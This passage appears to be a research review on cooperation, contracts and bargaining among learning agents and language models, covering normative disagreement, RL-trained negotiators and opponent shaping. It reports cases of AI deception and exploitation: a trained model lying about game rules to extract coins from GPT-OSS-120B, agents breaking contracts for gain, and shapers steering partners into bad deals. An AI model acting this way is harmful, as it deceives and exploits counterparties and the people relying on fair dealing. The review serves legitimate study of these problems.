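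Results for total reward can hide this problem, because payments between agents don't change the total. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that most methods that let agents reward their peers are still sensitive to changes in the game's rewards.

### Recent experiments with contracts

Recent work has moved to larger problems and to language models. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), agents that represent countries learn how much to cut emissions and can sign agreements in pairs. An agent that reduces its effort while the others maintain theirs earns more, but the others and the group as a whole earn less. Non-binding agreements leave this incentive in place, while binding ones penalize any agent that does less than it promised.

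*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models released in 2025. The models did not learn during the experiment, and each played against a copy of itself. Two players, Red and Blue, had to cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, plus 5 for each remaining chip. On unequal boards, Red could finish alone but Blue needed at least one of Red's chips.

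Without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but they broke 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. A binding contract that specified which squares each player would pay for raised Blue's average score on the unequal boards by 68% but did not significantly change Red's.

This contract protected the weaker player very well. On the shortest route, Red can score 70 alone, Blue scores nothing alone, and together they can score 140, so their Shapley values are 105 and 35. In about half of the contracts on unequal boards, the players agreed to pay for the same number of each other's squares. Red still scores 70 under such a swap, because it saves as many chips on its own moves as it spends on Blue's. If both finish, Blue also scores 70, twice its Shapley value.

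A second type of contract let players promise each other up to 20 points for reaching the goal. These contracts were often one-sided, with only one player receiving points on 39% of the unequal boards, and on 74% for the Qwen models. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gained an average of 7.4 points net from these payments. But one-sided terms need not mean exploitation here, because if the players swapped squares equally and Blue paid the full 20 points, the scores would be 90 and 50, still more favourable to Blue than the Shapley values.

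Contracts can also favour agents that understand them better. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had different language models play social dilemmas with one another. The models proposed payment contracts, voted for one and decided whether to accept it. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, contracts raised the average from 0.07 to 0.80. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without extended reasoning, reached 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. OpenAI's older GPT-4o reached only 0.45, up from −0.13 without contracts.

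Contract enforcement remains important for language-model agents. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that these agents broke contracts when doing so benefited them. Instructing them to honour their agreements made this less common but often reduced their gains substantially.

### When binding agreements protect weaker agents

The most important safeguard is to require consent from everyone an agreement could harm. Under Hughes and colleagues' rules for Gifting, two agents can sign an alliance that deprives the outsider of its third of the prize. If all three agents had to sign, the outsider could veto the alliance and keep its share.

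A veto guarantees an agent only what it would get without the contract, so the proposer in Christoffersen and colleagues' work can keep the whole gain even though everyone has to agree. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) explores offering every agent the same contract as one way to limit unequal treatment. Uniform terms prevent a proposer from giving a weaker agent a worse contract, but they don't by themselves stop it from offering everyone too little.

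Agents outside an agreement don't always lose. If two countries in the climate simulation cut emissions, a third benefits without signing anything or risking the penalty for broken promises. A small agent may therefore be better off outside. Exclusion is most harmful when the members' gains come from the outsider, as in Gifting, or when only members can obtain something the outsider needs.

How an agreement ends also matters. A contract that required payment for every pull of the lever would have protected the worker in Escape Room, because the payer could not have stopped paying while still benefiting from the worker's pulls. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) recommends that, where possible, software agents sign agreements that can end only by unanimous consent. Agents could secure these agreements with deposits that they lose if they leave. Such agreements would stop stronger members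 from abandoning a weaker one they no longer needed, but would also hold the weaker member to a bad deal. The same paper warns that an agreement among all the agents may be efficient for them and still be a cartel to everyone else.

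## Bargainers trained apart with different ideas of a fair split

Agents that learn together can settle on a convention, even an unequal one. Agents that different companies train separately can't do this before they meet, and each may have learned a different idea of a reasonable deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when two such agents bargain. Neither can turn to a third agent, so the main danger is that they reach no agreement.

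### Games with more than one way to cooperate

A bargaining problem, as Stastny and colleagues define it, has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Both agents want to reach one of these equilibria, but they prefer different ones.

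Suppose two agents want to attend the same concert, either Bach or Stravinsky, and get nothing if they choose differently. If Bach is worth 3 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, and Stravinsky is worth 2 and 3, the game is symmetric. They can toss a coin, and every impartial standard of fairness supports that solution. The researchers concentrate on asymmetric games such as this one:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
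|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss decides for both (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Different choices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A utilitarian maximises the total payoff and chooses Bach, while an egalitarian maximises the smaller payoff and chooses Stravinsky. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains and leads to the coin toss. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when separately trained agents follow standards that conflict in this way.

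Impartial standards rule out some demands. If the two possible agreements would give agents 1 and 2 either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, respectively, agent 2 would prefer the second. No impartial standard would support it, because it has a lower total, is less equal and leaves the worse-off agent with less.

The conflict between standards depends partly on whether the agents' payoffs can be compared. If we measured agent 2's payoffs in units half as large, Bach would give the agents 4 and 2, and Stravinsky would give them 2 and 4. The game would then be symmetric, so a utilitarian would have no preference and an egalitarian would toss a coin. The Nash solution is the coin toss in either case, because it doesn't depend on the units. When the payoffs are amounts of money, however, an owner can reasonably insist that the units matter.

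### What happens when both agents insist

Suppose the two agents play this game repeatedly. Agent 1 is a utilitarian and always chooses Bach, while agent 2 is an egalitarian and always chooses Stravinsky. Both get 0 in every round, although agent 1 could get 2 by switching to Stravinsky, or agent 2 could get 1 by switching to Bach.

They would also fail if they swapped standards. An egalitarian agent 1 would choose Stravinsky and give up the chance of 4, while a utilitarian agent 2 would choose Bach and settle for 1. Both would get nothing, even though each was trying to reach the agreement that is better for the other. So normative disagreement can cause a breakdown even when neither agent is greedy.

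Punishment can make the breakdown permanent. Suppose each agent follows its own standard until its partner departs from it, then always makes the choice that most limits the partner's payoff. Agent 1 punishes by choosing Bach, which leaves agent 2 with at most 1, and agent 2 punishes by choosing Stravinsky, which leaves agent 1 with at most 2. After one mismatch, both agents punish forever and get 0.

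Stastny and colleagues prove a general version of this result for repeated games. Agents that follow their standards perfectly with a partner that shares them can still get no more from a partner with a different standard than they could secure against an opponent determined to hurt them. Partners that share a standard never trigger the punishment, so a developer who tests an agent only against copies of itself will not discover the problem.

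### From self-play to cross-play

The agents were trained on four games. Two of the games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid and gain 1 for each coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. The agents cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The other two games, the repeated concert game and a variant of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin, were asymmetric bargaining problems. In the Coin Game variant, the agents can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping onto it together, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". Always collecting the cooperation coin produces the highest total reward but benefits one agent more. A more equal arrangement sometimes lets the other agent take a disagreement coin.

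Stastny and colleagues used two training methods that had produced cooperation in earlier work:

- **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** uses an explicit standard. The developer trains a pair of cooperative policies that maximise this standard, and another policy that minimises the partner's reward. During play, the agent compares the partner's actions with the cooperative policy and punishes what it classifies as defection.
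- **Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA)** is a form of opponent shaping, so each agent anticipates how its partner will learn. The developer doesn't specify a standard of fairness.

For tit-for-tat, the researchers used the utilitarian standard and an inequity-averse one, which takes the total reward and subtracts a penalty for differences between the agents' recent rewards. They compared games between agents that trained together (self-play) with games between agents from separate training runs (cross-play). They scored each result by whichever standard rated it higher, with 0 for a breakdown and 1 for the best possible result.

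In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents typically still cooperated when paired in cross-play. In the bargaining problems, their scores fell slightly when they had the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had different ones. In the variant of the Coin Game, two utilitarian tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 in cross-play and two inequity-averse agents scored 0.95, an average of about 0.89. Mismatched pairs scored 0.12 with one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the other, an average of 0.52.

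The mismatched agents probably failed when each held the standard that favoured it. With the standards swapped, the agent that gains more from the cooperation coins is averse to inequality and will let its partner take extra coins. The partner is utilitarian and won't take them, so the two don't conflict.

Tit-for-tat failed in different ways in the two bargaining problems. In the concert game, the agents did not classify each other's choices as defection and kept making incompatible choices. In the variant of the Coin Game, they mistook some of a fair-minded partner's actions for defection and punished the partner.

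LOLA agents could also fail to agree, although nobody had given them a standard. In the concert game, some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, much as identical agents in the demand game can end up with different conventions. Agents from runs that had settled differently failed to agree when paired. In the variant of the Coin Game, most runs ended near the egalitarian outcome, so pairing agents from different runs caused fewer problems.

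The researchers' choices may have made the contrast between matched and mismatched agents sharper than it would be in practice. They chose training settings by how well agents performed in self-play. In the concert game, they also discarded runs in which agents trained on the utilitarian standard had learned the egalitarian outcome. Without such a check, two companies could agree on the utilitarian standard and still deploy agents that disagree.

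### Agents that can switch standards

A norm-adaptive policy can follow different standards depending on what has happened so far. Stastny and colleagues built one by giving tit-for-tat a list of acceptable standards:

1. The agent starts with a standard from its list, chosen at random or by preference.
2. If its partner appears to be following a different standard, the agent draws again from its own list and does not punish.
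3. If its partner is defecting, the agent punishes as before.

Suppose both agents in the concert game accept both standards, choose between them with equal probability, and notice a mismatch after one round. Each pair of choices has an even chance of matching, so the agents lose only one round on average before they agree. In the experiment, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

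In the Coin Game variant, the pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when only the inequity-averse agent accepted both standards. It scored 0.91 when only the utilitarian agent did, and also when both did.

However, an agent that accepts several standards gives its partner a reason to accept only one. The table below shows average payoffs per round in the concert game for agents 1 and 2, ignoring the few rounds lost before they agree.

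| | Agent 2 accepts both standards | Agent 2 accepts only the egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 accepts both standards** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 accepts only the utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does best by holding firm if its partner is flexible and by being flexible otherwise. This is the game of Chicken, which is itself a bargaining problem. Norm-adaptive policies therefore help agents that are willing to compromise, but the agents' owners still have to decide which agent will do so.

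A firm agent need not believe in its standard. A selfish agent 2 can choose Stravinsky every time because it then gets 2 instead of 1, and agent 1 cannot tell this apart from egalitarianism. An observer could test for sincerity by putting the agent in agent 1's role, where a sincere egalitarian would still choose Stravinsky and give up the chance of 4. Agent 1's list of standards limits the damage, because agent 1 still gets 2 and can punish demands that no standard on the list supports.

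Better design can't remove this trade-off completely. Suppose agent 2 is an egalitarian that cannot be exploited. Then agent 1 must not be able to get more than 2 by insisting on Bach, or it would have a reason to insist. Similarly, agent 2 must not be able to get more than 1 from an unexploitable utilitarian. When these two agents meet, they can therefore get at most 2 and 1, even if they can communicate. They would get the same payoffs by going to Bach a third of the time, going to Stravinsky a third of the time, and failing to agree the rest of the time. Tossing a coin between Bach and Stravinsky would give them 3 and 1.5, which is 50% more for each, but an agent willing to accept the coin toss could be exploited by a partner that refuses to compromise.

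More recent learners also take advantage of flexible partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to extort a partner that adapts during play. When two of these agents played each other, their attempts at extortion pushed both towards cooperation. But asymmetric bargaining problems lack the obvious cooperative outcome that agents can move towards in the prisoner's dilemma.

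### Would a shared standard solve the problem?

Developers might avoid such mismatches by agreeing on a standard or using the same training method. The high scores of matched agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiment support this. So does *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), in which driving agents from five separate runs of the same method did about as well with one another as with partners from their own run. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a natural standard for agents to converge on.

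A shared text can also help agents coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. Both players gain 10 if the guess is correct and lose 10 if it is wrong. The first player can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 to let the other see the animal. Models from different companies scored well below the 5 they could have guaranteed by revealing the animal. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat", and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". When all the models received the same short statement of general coordination principles, they consistently chose the safe option.

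The players in that game had identical interests, so neither could gain from a different statement, but separately owned bargainers can. In the concert game, agent 1's owner gets 4 under the utilitarian standard, 3 under the Nash solution and 2 under the egalitarian standard, while agent 2's owner gets 1, 1.5 and 2. Choosing a shared standard is therefore another bargaining problem. The owners may also sincerely disagree about what is fair, as countries do when they divide the costs of climate policy.

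Owners have less reason to disagree if their agents often switch roles. An owner whose agent plays agent 1's role in a fraction q of games averages 1 + 3q under the utilitarian standard and 2 under the egalitarian one, so it prefers the utilitarian standard if q is more than a third. If each owner's agent plays that role more than a third of the time, both owners prefer the utilitarian standard to the egalitarian one and to the coin toss. Two trading firms that are equally often buyer and seller might therefore agree on a standard, but a supplier that always faces the same stronger customer doesn't have this reason to agree.

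Even owners who share a standard can disagree about the payoffs. Stastny and colleagues assumed that each agent knows the other's rewards, but a real negotiator may have a reason to misstate its own. If agent 2 claimed three times its true payoffs, the apparent totals would be 7 for Bach and 8 for Stravinsky, so a utilitarian would switch to Stravinsky. This exaggeration would not change the Nash solution. But if agent 2 claimed that Bach was worth nothing to it, the Nash solution would also select Stravinsky.

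Owners who can't agree on a standard may still agree on a fallback. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers programs that can read each other's code before they act. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their default strategies. If the result would be wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

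In their example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. If the assistants agree to use slot 3 after a deadlock, each owner gets 1 and neither assistant has to give up its opening demand.

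DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff from any efficient agreement. One assumption is that players don't expect others to punish them for this willingness. In the concert game, the result guarantees 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, which is exactly the limit for unexploitable agents with conflicting standards. These guaranteed payoffs rule out the worst outcome, but the players may still fail to agree on how to divide any further gains.

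### Recent tests with language models

Language models still cooperate less well in cross-play than in self-play, though recent tests have not directly repeated Stastny and colleagues' experiment. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios based on six simple games, cross-play scores were 6 points lower on average, with most of the loss falling on the most cooperative models. Its utilitarian, Rawlsian and Nash standards favoured the same outcome in 90% of scenarios. They disagreed only in Chicken, the one game in the set where they could conflict, so the 90% figure reflects the choice of games and doesn't show that normative disagreement is rare.

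*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cross-play among four models, including in a game whose two agreements favour different players. When the larger models played each other, the agreement they reached always favoured the same role, whichever model played it. This could be a useful shared convention, but that agreement was also listed first, so the models may have favoured the first option.

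Better reasoning may help agents coordinate, but the evidence is mixed. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents can reach an equilibrium by reasoning about how their partners play, but its first three experiments paired copies of a single model, which are unlikely to disagree about what is fair. Hayler and colleagues found that greater capability did not reliably improve coordination. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

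*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closer to testing a conflict over fairness. Two language-model agents debated for three rounds how to allocate scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent had an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, and the other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The debate partly moderated the biased agent, and the final allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. The agents with a framework did not follow it consistently.

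That result is encouraging, but the agents had nothing of their own at stake, and each submitted a final allocation whether or not they agreed. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an agent would give up some of its payoff to avoid a breakdown. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks usually involve either fixed partners or pure competition, so they miss this kind of bargaining.

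When language models bargain for their own gain, a bad deal may be a bigger risk than failing to agree. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the models accepted most offers, while agents that calculated probabilities and maximised their gains rejected many. In the buyer and seller negotiations of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models reached agreement easily, but the best one reached an efficient deal only 21.2% of the time and one that was also fair 8.5% of the time. Models that agree this readily may avoid the deadlocks that Stastny and colleagues observed, but a firm opponent could exploit them.

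## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to divide goods

Language models that agree too readily negotiate poorly. A developer can try to fix this with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for the goods or money it obtains. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained both sides this way, using small open-weight models in three two-player games. Ordinary training made the models greedy, but a form of opponent shaping restored much of the cooperation.

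### Trust-and-Split

The main game, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds, and in each round two players divide ten coins.

1. Each player privately receives a different hand: rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each coin at 1.
2. The players send one message each, in turn. They may lie.
3. Both players then state, at the same time, how many coins they claim.
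4. The game divides the coins and reveals both hands and both claims before the next round.

If the claims add up to ten or less, each player gets what it claimed. Otherwise, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims:

coins for player 1 = 10 × claim 1 / max(10, claim 1 + claim 2).

Suppose the player with the winning hand claims all ten coins. If the other player claims none, the pair earns 100 points. If the other player also claims ten, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so the pair earns 55. By claiming the coins, the other player gains 5 points and its partner loses 50.

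In a single round, a larger claim still always brings a player more coins, whatever the other player does, so the best choice is to claim everything. Against a claim of 5, for example, a player who claims 5 gets 5 coins, while a player who claims 10 gets 10 × 10/15, or 6.67.

Over many rounds, each player holds the winning hand about half the time. Each cell below gives the average points per round, first for the row player and then for its partner, if both claim everything whenever they hold the winning hand.

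| | Partner yields with the losing hand | Partner always claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Yields with the losing hand** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Always claims everything** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation. Greed gains a player 2.5 points per round and costs its partner 25.

Cooperation benefits both players only because the roles change. A player that has the winning hand in a fraction q of rounds averages 100q if both players yield and 5 + 45q if both are greedy, so it gains from mutual yielding when q is above 1/11. A player that always had the losing hand would get 0 if both yielded and 5 if both were greedy, even though yielding would raise the pair's total.

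The split rule also removes the right to refuse. The Q-learners that reached equal splits in the ultimatum game did so because responders learned to reject low offers. In Trust-and-Split, a player can defend itself only by claiming more in later rounds. The players can't deadlock, so the game tests for exploitation and waste.

The other two games have no messages. One is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. The players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. In the other game, Split No-Comm, the players see each other's values and divide hats, books and balls by the same proportional rule.

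### Standard training makes the models greedy

Piche and colleagues first used a standard method, group relative policy optimisation. The model plays several copies of a game with the same random draws. An action's advantage is its return minus a baseline, here the average return in the other copies, and a positive advantage makes the action more likely. One model played both sides, but each side learned only from its own reward, as independent learners do.

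Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up at the greedy payoffs in every game. The loss of cooperation was clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, where all of them began above the greedy level. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before dropping to the greedy level, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and moved directly to it. In Trust-and-Split, greedy pairs earned 27.5 points each per round, compared with a possible 50.

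The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split usually told the truth about their hands and then claimed all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing against a partner that claimed all the coins whichever hand it held. So honest messages are weak evidence that agents will share.

Rewarding each agent for the pair's total solved the problem only among agents trained the same way. These cooperators earned 49.9 points each with one another, but against greedy agents they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6. The cooperators gave up more than cooperation required, since a player that yielded only with the losing hand would have earned 25 against a greedy partner.

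### Trained negotiators against fixed opponents

A greedy agent gains most from a partner that keeps conceding. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which did not learn during the experiment and ran at low reasoning effort. On average over three training runs, the small model began to exploit the large one after about 50 steps, and the gap in rewards kept widening.

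The trained agent tricked its opponents partly by lying about the rules. In some rounds, it claimed that scissors beat rock, which made it appear to value the coins more, and asked its opponent to claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B, running at low effort, went along with this. In one published example, it worked through the arithmetic without considering that its opponent might be lying. GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, fell for the same claim in a single run, though the trained agent needed about 150 steps to start exploiting it. Both are 2025 models, and low effort may have made them easier to fool.

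Newer models can also get worse terms against a trained opponent. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 models to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. They tested the sellers against two buyers that the sellers had not trained against, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. On a scale where 1 is the best possible contract for the seller and a failed negotiation scores −0.3, the best seller with 12 billion parameters scored 0.601, compared with 0.525 for the 12-billion-parameter model before training. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 as a seller in the same negotiations.

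Much of this improvement came from buyers' losses. At the lower of two learning rates, the buyer's loss was 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter model and 93% for the 31-billion-parameter model. At a rate three times as high, these figures fell to 55% and 48%, and the two sides' combined gains rose. Training can therefore teach a seller to find better trades as well as to take more from the buyer, and the seller's score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

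A model can become a tougher negotiator without becoming exploitative. In an example from *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), an untrained model asked for all three food packages, then dropped its demand to one after a single rejection. Training made models concede more selectively, as a person delegating a negotiation would want. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters captured more than twice as much surplus as frontier models, including GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort.

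Reinforcement learning can make language models less selective about the deals they accept if the reward does not penalise unprofitable ones. This happened in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), where the reward was zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one.

### Learning that takes the other learner into account

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced opponent shaping with LOLA, a method that some of the agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments used.

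Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected return. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent imagines that its partner takes one learning step, Δθ₂, and changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇V₁,

where ∇V₁ measures how changes in the partner's policy affect agent 1's return. Agent 1 can influence Δθ₂, because the partner learns from rewards that depend partly on agent 1's behaviour. The extra term therefore favours behaviour that teaches the partner to do what is good for agent 1.

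Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. Two naive learners averaged −1.99, close to the score for constant defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04, mostly by learning tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so the LOLA agent took the larger share of the benefit. But the naive learner also did better than it would have with another naive learner. Chelărescu's measure, which compares an agent's return with what independent learners earn, would therefore not count it as exploited. The LOLA researchers nonetheless described LOLA as "a way to exploit a naive learner", and suggested that someone might find a way to exploit LOLA agents too.

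### How Advantage Alignment works

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a method that needs less computation. They assume that a partner is more likely to choose actions it expects to bring high reward. An agent can then encourage helpful behaviour by treating its partner well after being helped and badly after being hurt.

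Piche and colleagues adapted this method, Advantage Alignment, to language models. It replaces agent 1's advantage in round t with

A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

- A₁(t) is agent 1's own advantage, the only term that standard training uses.
- A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round. It is positive if the partner did better than average.
- The square bracket adds up agent 1's earlier advantages. It is positive if the game has gone well for agent 1 so far.
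- The discount γ, a number below 1, gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the whole addition. With β = 0, the method becomes standard training.

A simplified second round of Trust-and-Split illustrates the effect. Agent 1 has the losing hand and yields. Yielding earns it 5 points fewer than claiming everything would, and earns its partner 50 more. The program divides rewards by 100, so A₁(2) = −0.05 and A₂(2) = 0.5 if later rounds are ignored. The researchers set β to 2 and γ to 0.96 in this game.

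If the first round went well for agent 1, with an advantage of 0.2, the added term is

2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × (0.96 × 0.2) = 0.18.

The total is 0.13, so yielding becomes more likely. If the first round went badly, with an advantage of −0.2, the added term is −0.18 and the total is −0.23, so yielding becomes less likely. The same calculation makes an agent less likely to take coins from a helpful partner and more likely to retaliate against a greedy one. Duque and colleagues proved that under some conditions LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two agents' advantages.

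Piche and colleagues found that when β was too large, agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. They therefore chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greed.

The method needs the other agent's rewards during training to calculate A₂(t), but the finished model doesn't need them when it plays. A single developer that trains a model against copies of itself has all the rewards, but two rival companies would have to share theirs and trust each other's reports. A partner that reported twice its true gains would double the added term, and so double agent 1's incentive to yield after a good round.

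### How far cooperation returned

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5 models with eight random seeds and paired them with cooperative and greedy agents. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperative agents were the models trained on the pair's total, and the greedy agents were the models trained on their own rewards. In Split No-Comm, both were hand-written programs. The table gives average points per round. The figure for cooperative pairs in Split No-Comm was calculated from the rules.

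| Pair | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 each | 82.5 each |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 each | 127.5 each |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 and 50.6 | 68.3 and 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 each | 109.8 each |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 44.9 and 37.1 | 134.0 and 102.7 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 and 30.0 | 82.0 and 86.5 |

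In both games, Advantage Alignment recovered a little over 60% of the payoff lost to greed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated almost fully with one another. Against greedy partners, they earned only a little less than greedy agents did, and this shortfall was far smaller than that of unconditional cooperators. In one game of Trust-and-Split, an agent claimed more after its partner had been greedy, then went back to sharing two rounds later, once its partner was sharing again.

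The averages combine cooperative and greedy outcomes. In Trust-and-Split, six of the eight training runs produced cooperative agents and two produced greedy ones. If the two greedy runs earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. A developer who trains one such agent therefore has perhaps a one-in-four chance of getting a greedy one. The researchers traced the greedy runs to a growing mismatch between two calculations of how probable the model's own words were, which corrupted its training updates and eventually garbled its output.

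The failed runs may also explain why the agents appeared to exploit cooperative partners in Trust-and-Split. If the two greedy runs took 50.6 and left their partners 17.5, both sides averaged about 43 in the other six runs. In Split No-Comm, excluding two greedy runs in the same way still leaves the Advantage Alignment agents with about 131 and their partners with 114. Some of this difference probably comes from items that both players value equally. The cooperative program claims five of these, so an agent that claims all ten gets 6.67, as in the single-round example. The agent has no reason to claim less, because the cooperative program never retaliates.

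The researchers also trained new agents by the standard method against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. These learners had the same goal as the one that exploited GPT-OSS-120B, but they learned to cooperate because greed no longer brought them a higher reward. This is a stronger test than a match against agents that are always greedy, since the learners could search for a weakness. But they searched by only one method, and a different attacker might find a weakness they missed.

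The results depended on the shaping term and two other parts of the training. Without the shaping term, all runs became greedy in all three games. The agents also played half their training games against older versions of themselves, and without this variety they became greedy in Split No-Comm. Comparing games with the same random draws was essential in Trust-and-Split. Instructing a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

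The method may not transfer easily to other models. The researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, and all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

### Steering a learner into a bad deal

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), posted a month before the results of Piche and colleagues, used shaping mainly to gain an advantage. Its method, ShapeLLM, trains one language model to influence another that is learning in the ordinary way. Both models were copies of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters.

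In each trial, the two models play five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updates its policy after every episode, while the shaper updates only after the whole trial. Because the shaper's update uses its total reward from the trial, it can learn to accept an early loss if this changes its partner's behaviour later. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both players cooperated. Unlike LOLA, the shaper doesn't need access to its partner's parameters.

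The table below gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 and −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper prefers mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 and 2.86 |

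In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets nothing, so the shaper was defecting almost all the time while its partner kept cooperating. The partner earned 0.10 per round, when it could have earned about 1 by defecting. That is also well below what two ordinary learners get, so this is exploitation by Chelărescu's measure too. The shaper cooperated more at first and then cut back in stages, much as the payer in Escape Room gradually stopped paying the worker.

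In Chicken, pairs of ordinary learners settled on either of the two stable outcomes, while the shaper forced its partner into the worse position almost every time. The same tactic could help a firm opponent win conflicts over fairness standards, which have the same structure as Chicken.

The stag hunt turned out well for both players because the outcome that was best for the shaper was also best for its partner. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, but with a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stag. In the last game, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. The partner still learned to cooperate.

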